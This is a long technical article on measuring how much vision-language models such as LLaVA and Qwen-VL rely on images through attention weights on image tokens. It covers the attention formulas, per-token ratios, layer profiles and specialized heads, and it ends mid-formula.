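# Attention to image tokens as a measure of how much vision-language models rely on images

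## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what relying on it means

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Given a photograph and a question, it answers in words. A separate network, the vision encoder, first turns the photograph into a list of vectors. These vectors become the image tokens, which go into the same input sequence as the question's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaVA, Qwen-VL and PaliGemma are widely studied families of such models. All have open weights, so anyone can download and inspect their internal numbers.

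A vision-language model's answer to a question about a photograph can come from the photograph or from what the model learned in training, and researchers often want to know how much came from the photograph. Many of them look at attention, the operation by which a language model copies information from one position in its input to another. Each copy has a weight, and the sum of the weights on the image tokens is the image share. Whether the image share measures the model's reliance on the image depends on how the model works and on what "reliance" means.

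### From photograph to image tokens

Suppose a vision-language model is given a photograph of a yellow banana and asked, "What color is the banana?" In LLaVA, the model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the photograph passes through a vision encoder, then a projector, then a language model. Most current vision-language models have the same layout, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on reducing the computation they need.

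The encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. It divides the photograph into a grid of square patches and produces one vector per patch. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives the sizes for two later versions of LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5 divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid, which makes 576 image tokens. Each token corresponds to a patch 14 pixels wide, but it also contains information that the encoder has mixed in from the rest of the picture. LLaVA-NeXT encodes up to five such groups, or 2,880 image tokens.

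The encoder's vectors do not have the right length for the language model, so the projector converts them. In the original LLaVA it is a single learned matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ contains the encoder's output and $H_v$ contains the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead of the matrix (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). In both cases, each image token has as many dimensions as a word embedding, the vector that represents a text token at the model's input.

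The image tokens often come in the middle of the text, as *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) notes. In the banana case, the sequence might start with some standing instructions, followed by 576 image tokens and then a question of perhaps ten tokens.

Liu and colleagues built the original LLaVA from Vicuna, a language model that already worked well on text alone. They first trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 captioned images. Then they trained $W$ and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of instructions about images for the chatbot version. So the language model had already been trained on a lot of text, and had presumably learned to associate bananas strongly with yellow, before it received any image tokens.

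### One attention head

The language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the basic calculation. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

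To settle how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, the head compares the query of $i$ with the key of $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The number $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products between long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores would make the network hard to train. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

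$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

No weight is negative, and the weights over all visible positions sum to one. Finally, the head adds up the value vectors, each scaled by its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The sums stop at $i$ because of causal masking, which lets a position take information only from itself and earlier positions. In practice, the program sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, and the softmax turns these into weights of zero.

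An attention weight is a share of a fixed total, so the weight on an image token can fall without any change in how well the query matches the image. In a toy case with three visible positions, the first token of the sequence has a score of 1, an image token on the banana's peel has a score of 2, and the word "banana" has a score of 0. Their weights are about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the first token's score rises to 3 and the other scores stay the same, the weight on the peel falls to about 0.26.

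### Layers and the residual stream

A head's output does not replace the vector at its position. It goes through one more learned matrix, $W_O$, and the layer adds the result to what was already there, along with the results of the other heads. A feed-forward network then makes an addition of its own. Leaving out some normalization steps, a layer does this:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \sum_h o_i^{h} W_O^{h}, \qquad x_i' = \hat{x}_i + \mathrm{FFN}(\hat{x}_i)$$

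The index $h$ runs over the heads. Each head has its own matrices, so one head can put most of its weight on the banana while another puts most of its weight on the question mark. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. The feed-forward network handles each position separately, so attention is the only part of the language model that carries information from one position to another. Much of the case for measuring image attention depends on this.

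An image token changes as it passes through the model's layers. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) trained a LLaVA-style model and looked for the word embeddings closest to each image token at the input. The matches were meaningless strings such as "_status", with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 for most patches. At the model's output, the same positions often gave sensible words, such as "tail" and "belly" for patches of a cat.

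Kim and colleagues then trained a version in which image positions received nothing through attention, while text positions could still take information from image positions. On tests that depend heavily on vision, the average score fell from 39.3 to 24.9 for the model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 45.0 to 40.8 for the one with 7 billion. Some of the visual processing evidently happens among the image tokens inside the language model. So in a late layer, an attention weight on "the peel" applies to a vector that also contains information from other parts of the sequence.

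### Processing the prompt and generating the answer

The model first runs the whole prompt through all its layers in a single pass, called prefilling. The question comes after the image of the banana, so under a causal mask the question tokens can take information from the image tokens, but the image tokens can't take any from the question. A final linear step and another softmax then turn the vector at the last prompt position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If "yellow" has the highest probability, a model that always picks the top token prints "yellow".

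After that, the model generates one token at a time. It appends each new token to the sequence, calculates a query at that position and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens. It reuses the image tokens' keys and values from prefilling at every step, so it processes the photograph only once, however long the answer is.

Where to measure attention depends on the form of the answer. In their work on LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues asked a model for the color of a man's shirt and got a full sentence. When they added an instruction to use a single word or phrase, the model answered "Yellow." A model produces the first word of its answer at the last prompt position, so attention measured there relates to the choice of color in the one-word answer, but to the choice of "The" in the full sentence, where the color word comes several steps later.

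### Why image attention looks like reliance

*Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) states the main premise that, while generating, the model gets information about the image only from the projected image tokens. Only attention can move that information to other positions, and the attention weight scales what it moves. So a model that copies more from the image seems to use the image more. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts from this view and shows a map in which the word "bird" has high attention weights on the bird in the picture, but the paper is mostly about high weights on patches unrelated to the word.

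If every later position gave the image tokens a weight of exactly zero, in every head of every layer, the content of the photograph could not affect the answer. In real models, however, the softmax gives every visible position at least a little weight, and inferring reliance from weights above zero is less secure. A weight of 0.6 determines how much of a value vector the head copies, but not what the vector contains or whether any later layer uses it. This is one reason researchers argue about the faithfulness of attention weights, meaning how well they reflect what produced the output.

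There is also some evidence that attention to the image rises when a question depends more on it. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recolored pictures of everyday objects, so that a strawberry might be blue, and asked about the color of "this" strawberry or of "most" strawberries. Changing "most" to "this" raised LLaVA-NeXT's attention to the image tokens by 13 percent on the color task, an increase they call modest.

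### Where attention goes, what the answer depends on, and whether it is right

Back to the banana. The photograph shows a yellow one and the model answers "yellow".

A researcher can see where the attention went by recording the model's attention weights during a single run. Whether the output would change if the image changed is a causal question, and answering it takes at least two runs, for example one with the yellow banana and one with a green banana. Here, modality reliance means how much the output causally depends on what the image, or the text, contains. Checking the answer's accuracy requires only the answer and the photograph.

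Asking the color of a yellow banana is a poor test of reliance on the image, because a model can answer "yellow" correctly from sight or from habit. Researchers call such a habit a language prior, an answer that the wording of the question makes likely before the model uses the image. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) uses green bananas to explain the problem. It also notes that on an early benchmark, without looking at the image, answering "tennis" to questions about sport was right about 40 percent of the time, and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right about 90 percent of the time. One standard model of that period scored 63.5 on an ordinary test but 39.7 on a test where the usual answers differed from those in training.

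Niu and colleagues wrote the causal question as a subtraction:

$$\mathrm{TIE} = Z_{q,v,k} - Z_{q,v^*,k^*}$$

$Z$ is the score of a candidate answer, $q$ the question, $v$ the image and $k$ the knowledge that the model gets by combining the two. A star means that the model does not have that input. The total indirect effect is the part of the score that the question alone cannot account for. They did not regard every influence of the wording as a fault, since "what color" usefully narrows the answer to colors, but it is a problem when the model answers "yellow" from the wording alone.

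Much newer models also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced the images with noise and reports an average score of about 95 percent on ordinary items and much lower scores on counterintuitive ones.

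These results make accuracy weak evidence that a model relies on images. The models may still have used the images when they had them, even for answers they could have guessed, such as "yellow." How much accuracy falls without the image also depends on the test. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy on 300 yes-or-no items fell from 94 percent to 50 percent without the image, because the model answered "no" to every item. When the images were partly blacked out, accuracy was 88 percent at the milder setting and 78 percent at the harsher one.

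A model can also be wrong because it relies on the image, so more reliance is not always better. Golovanevsky and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT what color "most" objects of a kind are. It was right 84 percent of the time with a normal picture and 38 percent with a recolored one. The correct answer for strawberries is red whatever the picture shows, but the model often gave the color in the picture.

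Whether a model appears to rely on an image also depends on how the image is changed. When asked "What color is the fruit?", a model might use the photograph to identify a banana, then answer "yellow" from a learned association. Replacing the banana with a cherry would change the answer, but replacing it with a green banana would not. Both experiments are sound, but the first tests whether the model relies on the image to identify the object, and the second tests whether it relies on the image for the color.

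How much a model attends to an image can also differ from how much its answer depends on the image. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They asked models two questions about the same recolored picture, "What color is this strawberry?" and what color a strawberry usually is, and kept the examples where the model answered the first with the color in the picture and the second with the remembered color. A small set of attention heads, 2.5 to 4.8 percent of the total, had a disproportionate effect on which color the model gave. Switching off the heads that promoted the remembered color changed 68 to 96 percent of the remembered-color answers to the color in the picture.

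In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads in this set put 0.19 to 0.24 more weight on the image, on average, when the question was about the strawberry in the picture. In PaliGemma, they put between 0.5 and 0.9 of their weight on the image under both questions, with almost no difference between the two questions. PaliGemma's answer still changed from the seen color to the remembered one, so a researcher could hardly have predicted the color from these heads' image share alone.

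## How attention to image tokens is computed

Researchers were adding up attention by modality before LLaVA existed. *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan et al., 2020) did this for UNITER, a model that takes an image and a caption as input but does not generate text. UNITER's input starts with a special token called CLS, followed by the caption, a separator token and a few dozen image regions from an object detector. UNITER has no causal mask, so CLS can take information from the whole sequence, and a task-specific layer usually makes its prediction from CLS's final vector. Cao and colleagues treated the attention from CLS to each modality as evidence of which modality matters more for that prediction.

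For each head $j$, they added up the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ from CLS to every token $i$ of a modality $M$, which is either the image or the text:

$$I_{M,j} = \sum_{i \in M} \alpha_{ij}$$

The version of UNITER they studied has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 of these numbers for the image and 144 for the text. They averaged the 12 heads in each layer to get a layer score, added up all 144 to get an overall score, and then took the mean over captioned photographs from the Flickr30k Entities dataset. They ignored the weights on CLS itself and on the separator, so the image and text scores do not add up to one.

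Text had the higher score on average, especially in the intermediate layers. Cao and colleagues concluded that text is the dominant modality and that the model relies on it more when making decisions. CLS did give more attention to text, but their claim about decisions is an inference, because this experiment recorded attention weights without changing the image or the caption.

The comparison had to exclude a second model, LXMERT, because it processes images and text in separate streams and its CLS token can't attend to both at once. Comparing modalities this way only makes sense when image tokens and text tokens divide the same total attention.

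LLaVA and similar models have no direct equivalent of the CLS token. Under their causal mask, the first token of the sequence can attend only to itself, so researchers now measure attention to image tokens from the end of the sequence, where the model produces its answer.

### From attention weights to an image share

A researcher runs the model on an image and a question, keeps the attention weights, and chooses which query positions, layers and heads to include. For each combination, the researcher adds up the weights on all the image tokens, and then averages the sums:

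$$S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|L|\,H}\sum_{i \in Q}\;\sum_{\ell \in L}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j \in I}\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of query positions, $L$ the set of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer and $I$ the set of image tokens. The result is the image share for one example, and papers usually report its mean over a test set.

The simplest choice of query position is the last token of the prompt. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) measures attention from that token, averages it over heads and keeps a separate total for each layer. Other papers measure attention from the answer tokens. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024), a paper on speeding up vision-language models, measures attention while the models generate answers and divides each layer's attention among four groups of tokens: the system prompt, the image, the user's instruction and the answer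 so far.

For each generated token, *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) averages the attention weights over the heads within each layer and then over all layers. If the prompt has $S$ tokens, this gives $S + g - 1$ numbers for the $g$-th token of the answer, one for each earlier token. The paper splits these numbers into image, prompt text and previously generated text, adds up each group, and averages each sum over all tokens in the answer. The three resulting proportions sum to one.

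In the same layer, attention to the image can be high from one query position and close to zero from another. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, gave models four solved examples of an odd-one-out puzzle, each with a picture and a label such as the color of the odd shape, and then a new puzzle. In the middle layers, attention from the labels to the correct shape in the pictures peaked clearly, but attention from the last token of the prompt to those same labels and shapes was close to zero and rose only in later layers.

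The choice of layers matters about as much. *RECAP* (2026) examined three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that image attention in the lowest layers was nearly the same for every text token. In the top few layers, it was noisy and depended strongly on which token came next. *RECAP* therefore averages over a block of middle layers. Small adjustments to its default settings changed its results little, but larger changes to the layer range had more effect, particularly pooling all layers. *Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used only the last layer, which *RECAP*'s reasoning would exclude, although it studied a different model, LLaVA-1.5.

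Most papers take the mean over heads, which hides how much the heads differ. A mean share of 0.40 could come from a layer where every head puts 0.40 of its weight on the image, or one where half the heads put 0.80 there and the other half almost nothing. A problem with taking the maximum instead is that, as *RECAP* found, it followed a small set of heads that varied from one generated answer to another.

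### Comparing the image with the text

The image share counts everything that is not an image token as part of the remainder. That includes the question, but it may also include standing instructions, separators, the tokens of the answer so far, and the first token of the sequence, which often has a large weight whatever it contains. Some researchers leave these out and compare the image only with the text. Wang and colleagues define visual token attention as

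$$\operatorname*{mean}_{h}\;\frac{\sum_{j \in I}\alpha_{j}^{(h)}}{\sum_{j \in I}\alpha_{j}^{(h)} + \sum_{k \in T}\alpha_{k}^{(h)}}$$

where $T$ is the set of text tokens and $h$ runs over the heads of the last layer.

This formula calculates the image's proportion for each head and then averages the proportions, so a head that puts very little weight on either modality counts as much as any other. Suppose one head puts 0.96 of its weight on the first token, 0.03 on the image and 0.01 on the text. A second puts 0.20 on the first token, 0.20 on the image and 0.60 on the text. If the first token is excluded, the image receives 75 percent of the first head's remaining weight and 25 percent of the second's, for a mean of 50 percent. Adding up the weights of both heads before dividing gives 27 percent.

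Other measures also adjust for the number of tokens, because a single image usually becomes far more tokens than the question about it. Let $A_M$ be the total attention on modality $M$ and $n_M$ the number of its tokens. Relative Attention per Token, or RAPT, divides the average attention on a token of one modality by the average over all $n$ tokens of the input, whose total attention is $A$:

$$\mathrm{RAPT}_M = \frac{A_M / n_M}{A / n}$$

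A RAPT of 1 means that the modality's tokens receive the average amount of attention. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) takes the measure from earlier work by Zhining Liu and colleagues and uses it to track a model through reinforcement learning on tasks such as the grid game FrozenLake. Image RAPT rose from 0.340 to 0.358 while text RAPT fell from 2.70 to 2.66, a change the paper calls modest.

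The image shares can be estimated from these figures. If the input contains only image and text tokens, the average of the two RAPT values, weighted by the number of tokens of each type, must be 1. About 72 percent of the tokens are then image tokens, and the image share is about 24 percent before training and 26 percent after it. These estimates are rough because the calculation treats averages over many examples as if they described one input.

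Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, use two related measures. The Modality Dominance Index, or MDI, is the average attention on one text token divided by the average on one non-text token, which in this setting is an image token:

$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{A_T / n_T}{A_I / n_I}$$

This is the per-token ratio. A value above 1 means that a text token gets more attention, on average, than an image token. The Attention Efficiency Index, or AEI, divides the text's share of attention by its share of the tokens:

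$$\mathrm{AEI} = \frac{A_T / (A_T + A_I)}{n_T / (n_T + n_I)}$$

Rearranging the terms shows that this is the same quantity as text RAPT, provided both cover the same tokens. The MDI is text RAPT divided by image RAPT. The three measures therefore contain much the same information, so finding "text dominance" with all three would not give three independent results.

The AEI also has a maximum that depends on the input. If text tokens held all the attention, the index would equal 1 divided by the text's share of the tokens, and it can't go higher. Models that divide their attention similarly can therefore have very different AEIs. In the last two layers, Wu and colleagues found that text holds nearly the same share of attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (45.6 percent) and Kimi-VL-A3B (47.4 percent). But the AEI is 14.24 for Qwen and 2.59 for Kimi, mainly because Qwen has 3,584 image tokens on average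 and Kimi about 414.

*Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) calculates a per-token attention ratio at each step of the answer and uses it to classify generated tokens as serving perception or reasoning. A high value of this ratio means that attention goes mostly to the image, whereas a high MDI means that it goes mostly to text.

### A worked example

Suppose a LLaVA-style model processes a prompt with 576 image tokens, 60 text tokens and a first token that belongs to neither group. Suppose also that, averaged over layers and heads, the image tokens receive 0.40 of the attention from the last prompt position, the text tokens 0.30 and the first token 0.30.

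The image share is 40 percent. Leaving out the first token raises it to $0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30)$, or 57 percent. The per-token ratio compares averages: a text token gets $0.30 / 60 = 0.005$ and an image token gets $0.40 / 576 \approx 0.00069$, so the text token gets 7.2 times as much attention. If the researcher counts the first token as text, 61 text tokens share 0.60 of the attention, and the factor nearly doubles to 14.2.

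| Measure | First token left out | First token counted as text |
|---|---|---|
| Image attention as a share of image and text | 57% | 40% |
| Per-token ratio (MDI) | 7.2 | 14.2 |
| AEI for text | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| RAPT for the image | 0.63 | 0.44 |

All of these numbers are computed from the same attention weights in the same run. A paper could report that the image gets most of the attention, using the 57 percent, or that text dominates by a factor of 14, and the arithmetic would be correct either way.

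Something similar happens with real data. Wu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of image questions that excludes questions a model can answer from the text alone. In the last two layers, image tokens got 54.4 percent of the attention on the input, but the MDI for the same layers was 33.10, which the paper describes as text dominance.

The two figures are compatible because there were about 30 image tokens for every text token. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the input, the image tokens would have received 97 percent, and any image share below that produces an MDI above 1. Whether 54.4 percent is low therefore depends on how one expects a balanced model to divide its attention. The per-token measures treat an even spread over tokens as neutral, but it's hard to see why a model that relied equally on both modalities would give 97 percent of its attention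 to the image. A 50–50 split between modalities isn't an obvious standard either, since some questions need the image more than others. Wu and colleagues describe both of their indices as diagnostic statistics of attention allocation, not causal measures of a modality's importance.

The 54.4 percent is also a share of the attention to input tokens, not of all attention. At each step of the answer, Wu and colleagues rescale the weights on the input tokens to sum to one, which removes attention to earlier parts of the answer. The answers averaged 208 tokens. If 40 percent of the attention went to earlier answer tokens, the image share of all attention would be about 33 percent. The definition sorts the input only into text and non-text, so the first token presumably counts as text.

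*Look on Demand* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by reporting both total attention and the average per token. Text tokens received substantially more attention per token, but image tokens received more in total in the early layers, and text tokens received more in total in later layers. The per-token averages alone would not show that change.

### Attention within the image

Adding up the weights on the image tokens also discards how the attention is distributed among them. With an image share of 0.40, a model could have put nearly all of it on a banana or spread it evenly over 576 patches, including the background. Some papers measure this separately with entropy:

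$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_{j \in I} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_{m \in I}\alpha_m}$$

The entropy is zero if all the image attention goes to one patch and about 6.36 if it is spread evenly over 576 patches. Wang and Li use entropy to find the layer where attention from the labels is most concentrated. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) treats total attention by token type, attention per visual token and entropy as separate measures.

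Attention summed over image tokens can be the same whether it is spread evenly or concentrated on a few tokens, but its distribution can greatly affect accuracy. When Wang and Li spread the attention evenly over the image tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the odd-one-out puzzles fell from 69 to 45 percent, about what it scored without any solved examples. The larger of the two Gemma 3 models they tested fell to 0 percent, well below its 48 percent without examples, so the change may have disrupted more than the model's ability to find the right shape.

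Another kind of measure compares attention between two parts of the image. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, placed objects in scenes where they do or don't belong, such as a ham on an office desk, and asked models to name them. For LLaVA-OneVision, they divided the attention on the object by the attention on the rest of the image. Without added noise, this ratio averaged about 0.19, which corresponds to the object receiving roughly 16 percent of the attention on the image. The ratio doesn't measure attention to text, and it could rise even if the image's share of total attention fell.

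### Models without a usable image share

Even in a model with ordinary attention, the weights may not be available by default. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention process the keys in blocks and keep only the running totals needed to calculate each head's output, so they never store the full table of weights. A researcher has to switch to a slower implementation, or save the queries and keys and recalculate the weights for the positions of interest. The second option takes much less memory. With an input of 3,700 tokens and 32 layers of 32 heads, the full tables have about 14 billion entries, but the rows for the last position have fewer than 4 million.

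Outsiders can't do either for closed models, because the companies that run them return answers, and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights. Asadi and colleagues could test GPT-5.1 without images, but they couldn't measure its image share. Claims about attention in closed models are therefore extrapolations from models with open weights.

In some architectures the measure doesn't exist or doesn't mean anything. Linear-attention layers replace the softmax with a fixed-size state that each new token updates, and later positions take information from this state instead of from the individual tokens. For some versions, one can calculate an implied coefficient for each earlier token, but these coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. If a model mixes linear layers with ordinary ones, the share of attention going to image tokens covers only the ordinary layers, and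 image information may also pass through the linear ones.

In models with separate cross-attention to the image, the image's share of attention is fixed. *CASA*, by Böhle, Royer and colleagues, reports that several early multimodal models used this design, while the leading current ones insert image tokens into the text sequence. In a typical cross-attention layer, the queries come from the text and all the keys come from the image, so the image share is 100 percent even if the image is blank. In the same model's self-attention layers, where all the tokens are text, the share is always zero. The size of the cross-attention layer's contribution relative to the vector it is added to can vary, but the attention weights do not measure this.

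### What a paper has to report

The order of averaging can change the per-token ratio considerably. Wu and colleagues report a ratio of 33.10 for the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but dividing their average totals by the average token counts gives about 25. The difference arises because they calculate the attention per token for each example first and then average over examples, so short questions raise the average for text. Suppose two questions have 40 and 200 text tokens, and the text tokens receive 0.45 of the attention in both. The averages per text token are 0.01125 and 0.00225, with a mean of 0.00675. Dividing 0.45 by the mean length of 120 tokens gives only 0.00375.

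The paper's appendix explains this, and also that the AEI uses the other order, so the two indices in the same row of the results come from different kinds of average. The appendix also includes the underlying numbers, so readers can check the other results. For Kimi-VL-A3B, the main results give a late-layer MDI of 28.39, but the appendix gives 0.0070 attention per text token and 0.0025 per image token, a ratio of 2.8. One of the figures is probably wrong, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point.

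To make a figure for image attention possible to interpret and check, a paper has to state:

- The query positions, and the form of the answer if the measurement is at the start of it.
- The layers and heads, and whether the paper takes a mean or a maximum over them.
- Which tokens count as image, as text and as neither. The first token, the separators, the standing instructions and the answer so far all need a place. Models that also generate pictures need a further distinction, and *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) separates the image tokens in such a model's input from those in its output.
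- The denominator, including any rescaling after the removal of some tokens.
- The number of image and text tokens, with total attention alongside any per-token measure.
- The order of averaging over heads, answer tokens and examples, and for a ratio, which modality is on top.

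## How image attention varies across layers and heads

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every query position has 1,024 image shares. To see how image attention changes with depth, researchers usually average the heads within each layer and plot the averages from the first layer to the last. This curve is the model's layer profile. Most published profiles of LLaVA and similar models start high and drop within a few layers, but their shape after the drop varies a lot from paper to paper.

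### The drop after the first layers

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* reported in 2024 that attention to image tokens drops sharply after the second layer. The experiment used LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 pairs of images and prompts, and 64 percent of the input tokens were image tokens. In the first two layers, an image token received about half as much attention from the answer as a token of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start). In the other 30 layers, it received 0.21 percent as much, and the system prompt received 85 percent of all attention. If the system prompt has about 35 tokens, these figures imply that all the image tokens together received roughly 3 percent of the attention in those 30 layers.

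The paper proposes that early layers gather image information into a few non-image "anchor" tokens, and that later layers attend to those instead. It also introduced FastV, which speeds models up by discarding the image tokens that receive the least attention after an early layer. Discarding half of the image tokens after layer 2 did not lower the average score of the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B. This is good evidence that many image tokens are dispensable after layer 2 on the tasks tested. But the other half remained, so the result doesn't show that the deeper layers could do without the image.

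Wu and colleagues measured the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, along with four other models, in their study of text dominance. These are their per-token ratios of text to image attention on MMMU-Pro:

| Model | First two layers | Middle two layers | Last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.84 | 54.96 | 26.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.33 | 92.21 | 24.46 |
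| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 8.07 | 15.63 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.27 | 3.78 | 28.39 (probably 2.8) |

For LLaVA, Wu and colleagues' early ratio of 1.91 is close to the FastV paper's "half as much." The late ratios differ widely, at about 16 for Wu and colleagues and more than 470 for the FastV paper. The FastV paper compares image tokens with the system prompt alone, which includes the heavily attended first token of the sequence. Wu and colleagues average over all the text in the prompt, most of which gets much less attention. Their late ratio also covers only the last two layers, while the FastV paper's covers the last 30.

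Wu and colleagues conclude that text dominance typically increases in deeper layers. The ratio is higher at the end than at the start in every row, but in the two larger Qwen models it peaks in the middle and then falls by more than half. Only in LLaVA and the smallest Qwen model does it clearly rise both from start to middle and from middle to end. Kimi's ratio is nearly flat and ends at 2.8.

### What happens after the drop

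Six of 32 layers are too few to show how attention changes through the model, but *What do vision-language models see in the context?* plotted every layer for models that wrote captions after seeing between zero and 16 captioned examples. In LLaVA and Idefics2, attention per image token was highest in the early layers, fell sharply, rose and fell again in the middle layers, and rose once more near the end. This shape changed little with the number of examples. The paper rescales each curve to run from 0 at its lowest point to 1 at its highest, so the plots don't show how large the late rise is in absolute terms.

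InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B showed the opposite pattern, giving image tokens very little attention in the early layers and more in the deeper ones. It was the only model in the comparison whose language model stayed frozen throughout training, and the paper suggests that the others learned to attend to the image in early layers because training could change their weights. That seems plausible, but InstructBLIP also condenses the image into a small number of tokens before the language model receives it, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

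Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) also report the middle and late rises in *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models via Dynamic Visual-Token Exit and Empirical Findings*. In four models, they found a lot of attention between image and text at first, then attention mostly among tokens of the same type, then renewed attention between image and text. They call these stages early fusion, intra-modality modeling and multimodal reasoning. The last name is stronger than the evidence supports, because the answers hardly depended on what the last layers took from the image tokens. Removing all the image tokens at layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered performance on the question-answering test GQA by only about 0.5 percent.

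Wang and Li's puzzle experiments show a fourth kind of profile. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave more attention to a text token than to an image token in every layer, while Gemma-3-12B alternated between layers that favored text and layers that favored images. Wang and Li interpret both patterns as a failure to integrate text and images, with the models handling one modality at a time. That doesn't follow from the attention weights, because a layer that attends mainly to text can still combine the two using what earlier layers took from the image, which is already in the residual stream.

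Gemma 3's alternation may have more to do with its architecture. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied the later Gemma 4, in which most layers use a sliding window, so each position can attend only to a limited stretch of tokens before it. In those layers, the question was too far from the start of the prompt to attend to the text token there that normally absorbs spare attention, and a few image tokens absorbed it instead. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fit in the window, a third to half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text. Gemma 3 also mixes sliding-window and full-attention layers, so something similar could produce its alternation, but Zhang and colleagues did not test Gemma 3.

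### Why the profiles disagree

These studies used different models, but their results would probably differ even on the same model. Wang and Li measured attention from the last token of the prompt to the four solved examples, but not to the picture in the new puzzle. Their finding that attention is "text-dominant in every layer" therefore describes how Qwen uses examples. A model could show the same pattern while attending heavily to the picture it has to answer about.

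The layer where image attention peaks can depend on how the heads are combined. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, took the maximum over heads in each layer of Qwen3-VL instead of the mean. Image attention was then strongest in the intermediate layers and much weaker in early and late ones. In a hypothetical model, every head in an early layer might put 0.40 of its weight on the image, while in a middle layer two of 32 heads put 0.90 there and the rest put 0.05. The early layer would have the higher mean (0.40 against 0.10), but the middle layer would have the higher maximum (0.90 against 0.40). So the early peak in LLaVA and the middle peak in Qwen3-VL may come from the different measures rather than from a difference between the models.

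*Look on Demand* found that text tokens overtook image tokens in total attention after the early layers, both in LLaVA-1.6-7B and in the Qwen-VL models. In Wu and colleagues' measurements of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image tokens still received more total attention than text tokens in the last two layers. One study measured attention at the first token of the answer on science questions, and the other averaged it over long answers to MMMU-Pro, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models.

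How attention to the image varies across layers depends on the task, even when the model and the measure stay the same. In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that LLaVA-type models had similar profiles on PointQA, a set of counting questions, and that these profiles kept changing through the middle layers. On two other benchmarks, the distinctive patterns appeared mainly in the first few layers. They suggest that PointQA requires a model to identify an object in one part of the image and then search the rest for more like it, whereas the other benchmarks' questions are more straightforward.

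### Heads that specialize in image tokens

Bi and colleagues focused mainly on individual heads in nine models, which were built on four families of language model and had 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. The PointQA answers are single digits from 1 to 7, so the researchers could measure attention for one answer token without interference from earlier parts of an answer. For every head, they averaged the total attention weight on the image tokens over 5,700 questions.

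A small number of heads had much higher image shares than the rest and clustered in particular layers. Some heads that otherwise gave the image little attention attended to it more when the question named an object, while drawing a box around the object in the picture had almost no effect. So a head's image share can change with the wording of the question.

Because a head can have a high image share while spreading its weight over the whole picture, Bi and colleagues combined the image share $\alpha$ with a concentration score $C$, based on entropy, which is higher when attention falls on fewer tokens:

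$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\bigl(1 + C \cdot f(\ell)\bigr)$$

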